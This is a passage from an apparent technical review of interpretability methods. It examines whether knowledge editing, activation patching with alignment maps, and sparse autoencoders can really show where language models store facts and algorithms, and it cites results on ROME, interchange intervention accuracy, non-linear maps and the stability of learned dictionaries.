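- **Models that take images.** *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with simply using the last three layers of Gemma 3. Tracing improved the basic success rate from 94.8% to 95.2%. It gained about four points on a stricter test of generalisation and lost about two on a stricter test of side effects.

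These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Hase and colleagues. Layers with larger average tracing effects may also be better for editing on average, even if tracing can't identify the best layer for a particular fact. Tracing would then be a reasonable way to narrow down the layers for an editing method. *Moir* (2026) still uses it this way, choosing the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. But it also makes the much stronger claim that the traces suggest "highly localized factual storage".

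### How an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Suppose an early layer adds 2 to the score of "Paris" relative to "Rome" whenever a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. A later MLP has a neuron with an activation of 1 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for every other landmark, but its output weight is 0, so it has no effect. Changing that weight to −5 brings the total to 2 − 5 = −3, and the model answers "Rome". The edit works without changing the answers for other landmarks, even though the later MLP played no part in recalling the original fact and the early layer still adds 2 for "Paris".

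Makelov and colleagues argue that ROME can work in much the same way. A rank-one edit adds a(b·x) to the MLP's output, where x is the neurons' activation, so b determines what the edit responds to and a determines what it writes. The vector b can pick up differences between subjects that the MLP used to discard because they lie in the null space of its original output weights W. The edit then turns those differences into a new output.

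To test this, they looked for a change to the activation that would imitate each ROME edit in GPT-2 XL without changing W. They subtracted (v·x)v from x for a suitable vector v, which has the same effect on the MLP's output as changing W to W − Wvvᵀ. In layers 20 to 35, this closely matched ROME. When they removed the part of v in W's null space, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. Removing that part doesn't change Wv, so the written vector keeps its direction, but the intervention loses its ability to respond to the subject.

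This shows how an edit can succeed without a stored fact, but not how often that happens. The remaining part of v has to produce the right output, which leaves little freedom for it to recognise the subject as well. The score might therefore collapse even in a layer that did store the fact. The close match also begins at layer 20, after the tracing peak at layer 15. Makelov and colleagues add that creating a new pathway is not a defect in an edit, because edits are meant to change the model. But an edit's success does not show that the layer already stored the fact.

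### Truthfulness at random attention heads

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that even a natural safeguard, checking whether the same edit fails at random locations, can mislead. Wang and Veitch repeated a well-known experiment on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. The method trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the best probes, and steers each along the difference between its mean activations on true and false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful. The same steering did much worse on 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸) and often had no noticeable effect.

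That result is weaker evidence for the 16 selected heads than it looks. A head whose activations barely separate true from false answers also gives a noisy steering vector, which put random heads at a disadvantage. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The trained edit at the selected heads worked about as well as training all the attention layers, and trained edits at random heads were often just as good.

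They then trained edits for 24 random heads, one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If that proportion holds for the whole model, about 200 of its heads would work, although a sample of 24 is compatible with anything from about 70 to 430.

Wang and Veitch conclude that successful editing, by itself, provides little or no evidence of localisation. They see no useful sense in which a behaviour is located somewhere if editing a random location works equally well. Their argument is a convincing objection to monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads, since changes elsewhere could alter the behaviour. But the selected heads may still carry special information about truth, since they kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only assigns probabilities to given answers.

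The trained single-head edits were also not fully local to one head. Each edit adds (a·o)Wb to the residual stream, where o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer and W is the matrix that writes them to the stream. Wang and Veitch restricted b to the chosen head but let a read the outputs of every head. An edit could therefore use the other 31 heads to determine when a correction was needed, and use the chosen head's weights only to write it.

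## How flexible mappings can find any algorithm in any network

Patching along a direction can find a concept only if the network stores it along a direction. A network could also store concepts nonlinearly, and finding those would take a more flexible mapping from activations to concepts. But a sufficiently flexible mapping also finds concepts that the network doesn't use.

The theory behind interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Suppose we intervene on the network and then translate its state into the algorithm's variables. Alternatively, we translate first and then make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if both procedures always give the same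 result:

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Run gives the values of all the variables after the intervention, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. (IIA checks only part of this, because it compares just the final outputs.)

For the translation, we first convert the activations into new variables with an invertible function called an alignment map. We then assign groups of these variables to the algorithm's variables and ignore any left over. For example, two units might compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if x₁ = x₂, and exactly one is positive otherwise, so together they determine whether the inputs are equal, although neither does alone.

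*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that invertible translations can be combined with other valid abstractions. Distributed alignment search uses rotations as its alignment maps, but the definition does not require them to be rotations, or even linear.

### One circuit recoded as another

Geiger and colleagues use a small logic circuit to show how much a recoding can change. It decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, a task that researchers had also used to test distributed alignment search. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they are not. The circuit has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and three such gates:

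- B₁ compares A₁ with A₂.
- B₂ compares A₃ with A₄.
- C compares B₁ with B₂ and gives the answer.

A second circuit gives the same answers in a different way. Its first internal variable, D₁, compares A₁ with A₂, as B₁ does. But D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. No variable in this circuit records whether A₃ equals A₄.

We can still recover that information. If the final answer is 1, the second pair has the same relation as the first, and if it is 0, the second pair has the opposite relation. B₂ is therefore the XNOR of D₁ and D₂. Replacing (D₁, D₂) with (D₁, XNOR(D₁, D₂)) is an invertible recoding that turns the second circuit's internal variables into those of the first:

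| Inputs | D₁ | D₂ (the answer) | Recoded B₁ | Recoded B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The recoded circuit also passes patching tests. With (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base input and (1, 0, 1, 1) as the source, copying D₁ from the source leaves the output at 0, because nothing reads D₁. Copying the recoded B₁ instead gives B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 0. These values convert back to D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1, so the output changes to 1. The first circuit also outputs 1 when both pairs are unequal. The match holds for every choice of base and source, so the second circuit has an IIA of 100% for the algorithm, even though it never carries out one of the algorithm's steps separately.

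The recoding does this by changing D₂ whenever a patch changes B₁. Similarly, setting B₁ to 0 in the first circuit corresponds to holding D₁ at 0 in the second and rewiring D₂ to output 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ. A rotation could not produce this recoding. If we write true as +1 and false as −1, XNOR multiplies its two inputs, which no linear map can do.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a suitable recoding almost always exists. Take any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, some map makes the network and the algorithm agree on every interchange intervention. The theorem has five assumptions:

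- One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.
- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output. This can fail in a language model whose activations have too few dimensions for its vocabulary, but such failures seem to be rare.
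- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly for every input.

A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable V, and we want to locate it in the first of two new coordinates.

1. Define the map so that the activation for input number n becomes (n, n). Each coordinate now identifies the input by itself, so the first coordinate determines the value of V.
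2. Copy the first coordinate from a run on input 12 into a run on input 7. The result is (12, 7), which no normal run produces. It still identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would output for input 7 if V had its value from input 12.
3. Because (12, 7) never occurs normally, we can still choose which activation it stands for. Choose one that never occurs normally either, and from which the network produces the algorithm's output.

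The third assumption guarantees that at least one activation leads to that output. Small changes to this activation don't affect the output, so infinitely many nearby activations lead to the same output. Every mixed pair can therefore have its own activation, which keeps the map invertible.

The map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers for every pair of inputs, and the network's later layers only have to read out the answer. The network may have nothing that corresponds to V. The choice of location for V is also arbitrary, because each coordinate contains all the information about the input and either could have been used.

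The fifth assumption matters only when there is no patch or when the base and source are the same input, because the map can't correct the network's answer in those cases. Almost all other patches produce a mixed pair, and the map can assign the right answer to it. A network that fails a task can therefore still get a nearly perfect IIA.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. To test whether such maps can be found, Sutter and colleagues used gradient descent to train reversible neural networks as non-linear alignment maps. They measured IIA on inputs they had not used to train the maps.

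The first task, called hierarchical equality, was to compare two pairs. The network had three hidden layers with 16 units each. With linear maps, IIA dropped in the third layer for two algorithms, one that checks both pairs separately and one that checks only the first pair before computing the answer. A researcher might conclude from this that these comparisons are located in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, however, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. In an untrained network, the most complex map reached more than 80% IIA at the first layer in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

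The second task was indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models had learned the task by the end of training. Yet non-linear maps gave an IIA of 100% for untrained models of all four sizes. The two smaller models had a lower IIA after training than before.

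Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to solve the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training started. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

The result with untrained models shows that a flexible map can pass even when the network has learned nothing. But researchers usually study trained networks, where a map could lead them to the wrong algorithm. Sutter and colleagues tested this in a third experiment by training networks to use a known algorithm. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R are each true if two particular objects are equal. This is logically equivalent to "Q and (P or R)", but the two formulas have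 different intermediate results.

Researchers trained one network to store "P and Q" and "Q and R" in its second layer. With linear maps, that algorithm had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), while the other algorithm had about 75%. They trained another network to store Q and "P or R", and the other algorithm had about 65% in that network. IIA with linear maps therefore identified the right algorithm in both networks. With non-linear maps, the difference in IIA between the two algorithms almost vanished in the first network and disappeared in the second.

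Non-linear maps did not find every algorithm. One candidate for hierarchical equality copies the first object and does everything else in the final step. Its IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. The network still had the necessary information, since 1.28 million random inputs all produced different activations. A non-linear map reached more than 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000, but no more than 55% with the full set of 1.28 million. The map that the theorem describes was probably too complicated for the reversible network to express.

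Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn the maps they had proved to exist. That description is fair only for this algorithm.

### Choosing how flexible the map should be

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps will miss anything a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow unrestricted maps, they will find almost anything they look for.

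One response is to treat linearity as an empirical hypothesis about networks. Geiger and colleagues note that small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols have a clearly non-linear code, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its order of magnitude gives the symbol's position. But they know of no pretrained large language model shown to represent a causal variable non-linearly. Some features need several dimensions, but a subspace can still hold them. This makes linear maps a reasonable default for language models, though the evidence comes largely from methods that could find only linear representations.

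Sutter and colleagues raise the same worry about circularity. In the largest Pythia model, they found it intuitive to trust the linear maps because these improved as the model learned the task, but they admit they can't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, which suggests those maps had learned part of the task themselves.

Another response is to limit the map's complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes. Besides control tasks, they proposed reporting accuracy at each level of complexity and using minimum description length, which measures the information needed to specify the probe and correct its errors. This criterion would rule out the map from the proof, because a lookup table for every pair of inputs would need a very long description.

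A complexity score is less helpful for realistic choices. Suppose a linear map has an IIA of 85% and a two-layer map has 98%. The extra 13 points could come from a non-linear code in the network or from the map's own computation, and we can't tell which from a complexity score. Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate about probes never produced an agreed answer, and recommend deciding case by case.

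### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before anyone applied it to neural networks. The philosopher Shagrir recounts two well-known examples. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. In 1992, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

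The basic trick is to choose the labels after the states have occurred. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock's exact physical state changes from moment to moment, for example as it warms up. If we label its first and third states A and its second and fourth states B, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that one could do the same with the changing shadow of a falling leaf.

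Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails because implementation requires much more than labelling one sequence of events. The labels don't specify what the rock would have done if the automaton had been in another state or received another input. Chalmers also proposed using automata whose states have several components, each mapped to a separate part of the physical system.

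Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Interchange interventions test what would happen under other conditions, and the alignment map gives each variable of the algorithm its own coordinates. The construction therefore meets the kinds of requirements that Chalmers added, yet it still allows almost any algorithm. It is weaker in one respect, because it applies only to networks that already solve the task and so not to objects such as Putnam's rock.

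Geiger and colleagues themselves accept the result. They see no reason to deny that a network implements an algorithm if researchers want to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables and an alignment map lets them do so perfectly. But they think that many true claims of this kind explain very little. On this view, the second logic circuit does implement the first one, but saying that it works by comparing each pair separately would be a poor explanation.

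That position is consistent, but if "the network implements this algorithm here" can be true of incompatible algorithms and arbitrary coordinates, its truth no longer shows where the network stores anything. We would need a further test to find that out.

### Generalisation to new inputs

Geiger and colleagues propose prediction as that further test. They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child compares each pair separately, we would expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too, as long as they can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. Similarly, the first logic circuit would need only a way to compare arrows, while the second would need a new D₂ that handles all four objects at once. The two explanations therefore lead to different predictions about the new task, even though they agree on the original one.

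There is some evidence that this works for language models. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) locates a causal variable inside a model, then uses it to predict whether the model will answer new questions correctly. Geiger and colleagues give an example where the task is to determine whether a price lies between two numbers, and the new questions use a different currency. The located variables helped predict the model's success where other methods could struggle. The study used only linear maps, so it shows that some linear localisations are useful, but not that a non-linear one would have failed.

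Testing whether maps generalise also reveals some of the false matches in untrained networks. In the main experiment on indirect objects, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still had perfect IIA, and linear maps had fairly high IIA.

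A likely reason is that an untrained model represents each name by an unrelated random vector, so what a map learns about one name doesn't help with another. Training gives names something in common that a map can use. The test therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one, but it may not distinguish between two algorithms in a trained network. In the experiment with P, Q and R, the wrong algorithm passed with a nearly perfect IIA on new inputs, but those inputs came from the same distribution as the training data. A more demanding test might have separated the two algorithms.

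### False matches with linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions and testing it on new examples still isn't enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Parasite Features* with a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs ("the woman are").

Suppose a unit g is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and no other part of the network uses it. A second unit s determines the verb, which is singular if s is negative and plural if s is positive. Both words are singular, so s is −1 for both. We can replace the coordinates (g, s) with (g + s, g). This map is linear and invertible, since the second new coordinate is g and subtracting it from the first gives s.

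| Run | g, s | g + s, g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | −1, −1 | −2, −1 | Singular |
| "woman" | 1, −1 | 0, 1 | Singular |
| "man", with the first new coordinate from "woman" | −1, 1 | 0, −1 | Plural |

In the patched run, s is 0 − (−1) = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The patch has used a difference in gender to change the verb's number, although gender has no influence on the verb in the network. If we were limited to rotating the coordinates and patching along one direction, s could rise from −1 to at most 0, which is not quite enough to make the verb plural.

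Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They rotated the activation, applied a linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates, and patched one of the results. This made the model follow the false rule on test sentences held out from training. Pure rotations also had some effect, but it was weaker and less consistent.

They also proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another direction controls the output, and the groups are compact enough relative to the distance to the point where the output changes. The two directions can be unrelated. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

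This resembles the null-space problem that Makelov and colleagues identified, but the direction that controls the output need not be dormant. The model may regularly use it for real plurals, so the patched activation can look normal, which makes the error harder to detect.

The second example is more worrying than the rule about gender, which nobody would seriously propose. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that language models might store a "carry the one" variable when they add two-digit numbers. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to 11, so there is a carry. If the model uses this variable, patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should lower the answer by 10, to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked on held-out sums.

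Removing the two dimensions that this map used reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points over ten trials. So the model barely needed the map's two dimensions for addition. Other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, but that would not easily explain another of their results. The same kind of map could use the difference between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, although a real carry variable should change it by exactly 10.

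Held-out examples can't expose this kind of error, because the differences between the inputs are real and recur in new sentences and new sums. The map adds the connection between those differences and the output. In the example with g and s, copying *both* units from "woman" to "man" would leave the verb singular, which shows that the network itself makes no such connection.

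## Learned dictionaries and the conditions for recovering true factors

Probes, patches and alignment maps all start from a concept or algorithm that the researcher has chosen, which makes it easy for researchers to find what they were looking for. The alternative is to treat the activations as mixtures of unknown factors and try to recover all the factors at once. If only one set of factors could have produced the activations, the location of each factor wouldn't depend on anyone's hypothesis.

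### Recovering mixed factors

Suppose two hidden factors c₁ and c₂ produce a two-unit activation h = Gc. Each column of the matrix G is the direction in which one factor changes the activation. We see h for many inputs but know neither G nor c.

If the factors are independent and each follows a standard bell curve (a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1), the task is impossible. Their joint density is proportional to

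e^(−c₁²/2) × e^(−c₂²/2) = e^(−(c₁² + c₂²)/2),

which depends only on how far the point (c₁, c₂) is from the origin. Any rotation Q therefore turns c into new factors Qc that are also independent standard Gaussians. Since Gc = (GQᵀ)(Qc), the new factors with the new directions GQᵀ produce exactly the same activations. (The network and its weights stay the same here, unlike in the symmetries discussed earlier. Only the explanation rotates.)

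Now suppose a coin flip sets each factor to −1 or +1. The four possible points are the corners of a square, and a 45-degree rotation moves them to (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The rotated factors are no longer independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other is 0. We can therefore reject this rotation by looking at the data.

Comon proved in 1994 that this works in general. If the mixing is linear and loses no information, and at most one of the independent factors is Gaussian, the data determine the factors up to order and scale. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, rederive the result by listing which changes of the factors each assumption allows. Linear mixing allows any invertible matrix, and requiring the factors to be independent with variance 1 leaves only rotations and reflections.

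The last step uses a theorem by Darmois. If two different weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. A rotation that does more than reorder the factors or flip their signs puts at least two of them into several sums each, so at least two would have to be Gaussian. (Squires and Ravikumar's version permits only reordering, but flipping a sign also keeps the factors independent.)

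These conditions no longer guarantee recovery if the mixing can be any invertible function. Take two independent standard Gaussian factors and rotate each point around the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin. This turns each circle around the origin without changing the distribution of points, so the new coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians. But each is now a non-linear mixture of both original factors. If the original factors follow some other continuous distribution, we can transform each one separately into a standard Gaussian, apply the same rotation, and reverse the transformation. The result has the same distribution as the original factors, so non-Gaussianity no longer helps to identify them.

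Squires and Ravikumar credit Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) with the general result that independence among factors gives no meaningful guarantee of recovering them when the mixing is unrestricted. They cite Locatello and colleagues (2019) for the related point that many neural methods for separating factors lack such guarantees. As with alignment maps, some restriction has to come from outside the data.

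### Sparse autoencoders

Comon's theorem needs at least as many dimensions as factors, and a language model probably represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on a different restriction, which is that only a few factors are active at a time. An SAE turns an activation h into a long list f of numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

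f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ keeps the latents from being negative and sets most of them to 0. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and S grows with the number or size of the active latents. In the original ReLU version, S is the sum of the latents. TopK SAEs drop this penalty and simply keep the k largest latents for each activation.

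Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 2) is 2 times the first plus 2 times the second, or about 2.83 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 4λ with two latents and about 2.83λ with one, so it favours the single latent.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparsity helps because it gives the data a geometric structure. If only one factor is active at a time, the activations lie on lines through the origin, and each line gives one factor's direction. If two are active at a time, the activations lie on planes. The plane for factors 1 and 2 crosses the plane for factors 1 and 3 along factor 1's line, so we can find that line from the crossing. But if factor 1 occurs only together with factor 2, its line lies in just one plane, and there is no crossing to find it from.

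Squires and Ravikumar prove a version of a 2006 theorem by Aharon and colleagues that makes this precise. With at most s active factors per activation, the dictionary is unique up to order and scale if

- the activation is exactly a weighted sum of the active factors' directions,
- any 2s directions in the dictionary are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others,
- every combination of up to s factors occurs, with strengths that vary freely.

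The number 2s comes from comparing two candidate codes for the same activation. Each code has at most s active factors, so subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2s directions that equals zero. If those directions are linearly independent, every weight must be zero, so the two codes are the same.

An ordinary SAE doesn't enforce the second condition, so Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training. An exact check is computationally infeasible for large dictionaries. A faster sufficient test uses the fact that any set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ directions is independent, where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.035, so the test can't confirm the condition for more than 14 active latents. That is too few for realistic cases. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable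 Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained GPT-2 dictionaries of this size with 64 active latents. The condition may well hold anyway, since randomly drawn directions almost certainly satisfy it.

Most uniqueness theorems compare only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) remove this restriction in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume a true dictionary with at most K active factors per activation and similar conditions on independence and variety. Under these assumptions, no other well-behaved dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than K active factors per activation, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K for some activation.

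### Where real activations may break the conditions

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty is lower for the larger dictionary, even though colour and shape are the simpler factors.

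The nine-latent dictionary uses fewer active latents than the supposedly true one. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Peng and colleagues, because the example lacks the variety that the theorem requires. No object has two colours, and "blue" and "square" always have the same strengths. If their strengths varied independently, the activations for blue squares would fill part of a plane, and no single direction could cover it. Whether a real model's concepts vary this freely is an empirical question, and it's easy to think of concepts that don't.

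Hierarchies cause a subtler problem. Suppose a text about jazz always activates "music" as well, with directions j and m. If music has strength 3 and jazz has strength 2, then

3m + 2j = 5m + 2(j − m).

The second version uses j − m as the direction for jazz. Each latent is active on the same texts as in the first version, so the number of active latents is also the same. The data can therefore determine when the jazz latent is active without determining its direction. Peng and colleagues treat such versions as equivalent, which is reasonable for labelling texts, but localisation also needs the direction, because a researcher would ablate it or steer along it.

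The theorems also assume exact reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries with 64 active latents left about 11% of the activations' variance unexplained, and the theorems don't establish how much dictionaries can differ with that much error.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether learned dictionaries are unique in practice. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and changed only the random seed for the initial weights.

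Since the order of the latents is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. 42% of the latents were shared, compared with only 30% in SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B.

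A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so a "shared" latent can still point in a noticeably different direction. But 0.7 is far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15. The matched cosines also fell into two distinct groups, one high and one low, which makes the threshold less arbitrary.

As more SAEs were trained, some of the remaining latents gained counterparts, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the nearest latent in a second SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model has no separate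 direction for those country names.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 96 seeds on GPT-2's residual stream. They counted a latent as reappearing if any decoder direction in another SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs ("stable"), and about 10% in at most 5% ("unstable"). These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's but don't contradict them, because Paulo and Belrose studied a different model, used larger dictionaries and also required the encoders to match.

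Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less than half as often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The automatically generated descriptions mentioned a substring for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones. The disagreement between seeds is largely unimportant to someone who wants a good summary of the activations, but it matters if the concept they are interested in falls on an unstable latent.

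### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2's residual stream. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the 768-latent dictionary. Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. Adding latents with a close counterpart usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice.

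Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents, to see whether these directions were combinations of simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These parts resembled the latents of smaller dictionaries. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. However, the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts listed above leave out much of the Einstein direction.

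Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion from dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. Their theory predicts that as a dictionary grows, it keeps the most common factors and adds rarer ones. They looked for one-to-one matches between directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries and those in each of the five larger sizes, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the two models they tested, 73% and 69% of the directions had a match in all five sizes.

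The two results are compatible because Peng and colleagues measure how much of a small dictionary reappears in larger ones, whereas Leask and colleagues measure how much of a larger dictionary is missing from a small one. A dictionary twice the size would have many new latents even if it kept all the old ones.

Feature splitting is harder to reconcile with a fixed set of factors. A small dictionary may have one latent for words that start with "a", while a medium one may have only separate latents for "ab", "ap", "as" and so on. Peng and colleagues found that the general latent disappeared at medium sizes, as others had reported, but came back in the largest dictionaries. When they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest, it never disappeared. At least in this example, the general latent vanished because the dictionaries were allowed too few active latents,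 not because the model lacked the feature.

The experiments tested models that turn a whole text into one vector, whereas most researchers look for concepts in residual streams. The guarantee for dictionaries that are too small also contains an unspecified constant, so we can't use it to determine which latents in a given dictionary are safe to rely on.

### Three causes of disagreement

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for an SAE trained on a sample of the data to learn the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. Both SAEs must have the same objective and enough data, training must reach the optimum, and every optimum must contain the same features. If the two dictionaries differ, at least one condition has failed, and the remedy depends on which.

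Training on too little data clearly reduces the overlap between dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a match. In one design, the share of matching latents was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction at 50 million was already close to the reference's. These figures may overstate how well independent runs agree. In two of the three example pairs they list, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely among thousands of latents unless the runs started from the same random weights.

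**Several dictionaries may be equally good.** For example, both versions of the jazz direction give a perfect reconstruction with the same number of active latents, so we can't choose between them by adding data or training longer.

Training may stop too early or settle in a local optimum that is worse than the best dictionary. For example, a run might use two latents for one factor and none for another, and small changes to the weights may not fix this. Other runs may fail in other ways. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to such local optima, which arise because the SAE's loss is not convex. But non-convexity alone is weak evidence for this explanation, because the loss would be non-convex even if the best dictionary were unique up to the order of its latents. Reordering the latents would give an equally good solution, while averaging two orderings would usually give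 a bad one.

Dictionaries from different runs could disagree because training missed a better solution, or because many solutions are about equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents fell as training continued but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so unfinished training explains part of the disagreement. They also built a dictionary from the features that reappeared most often across runs and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activations only about as well as dictionaries from ordinary runs, whereas we might expect it to do clearly better if those runs had stopped far from the best solution. Further training replaced some of its features with less reproducible ones. These results suggest that there are many nearly equal solutions, although they don't rule out that all of them are local optima of similar quality.

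**A concept may not be a single sparse direction.** A concept whose values lie around a circle, as the days of the week might, occupies a plane. Three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart can reproduce any point in that plane with at most two active at a time, and so can three others rotated by 60 degrees from the first set. No direction in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so a comparison that requires a cosine of at least 0.7 finds no matches, even though both sets describe the same plane.

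Different dictionaries are equally good in this case too, but the correct answer is the plane, and there is no single true direction in it for a better method to find.

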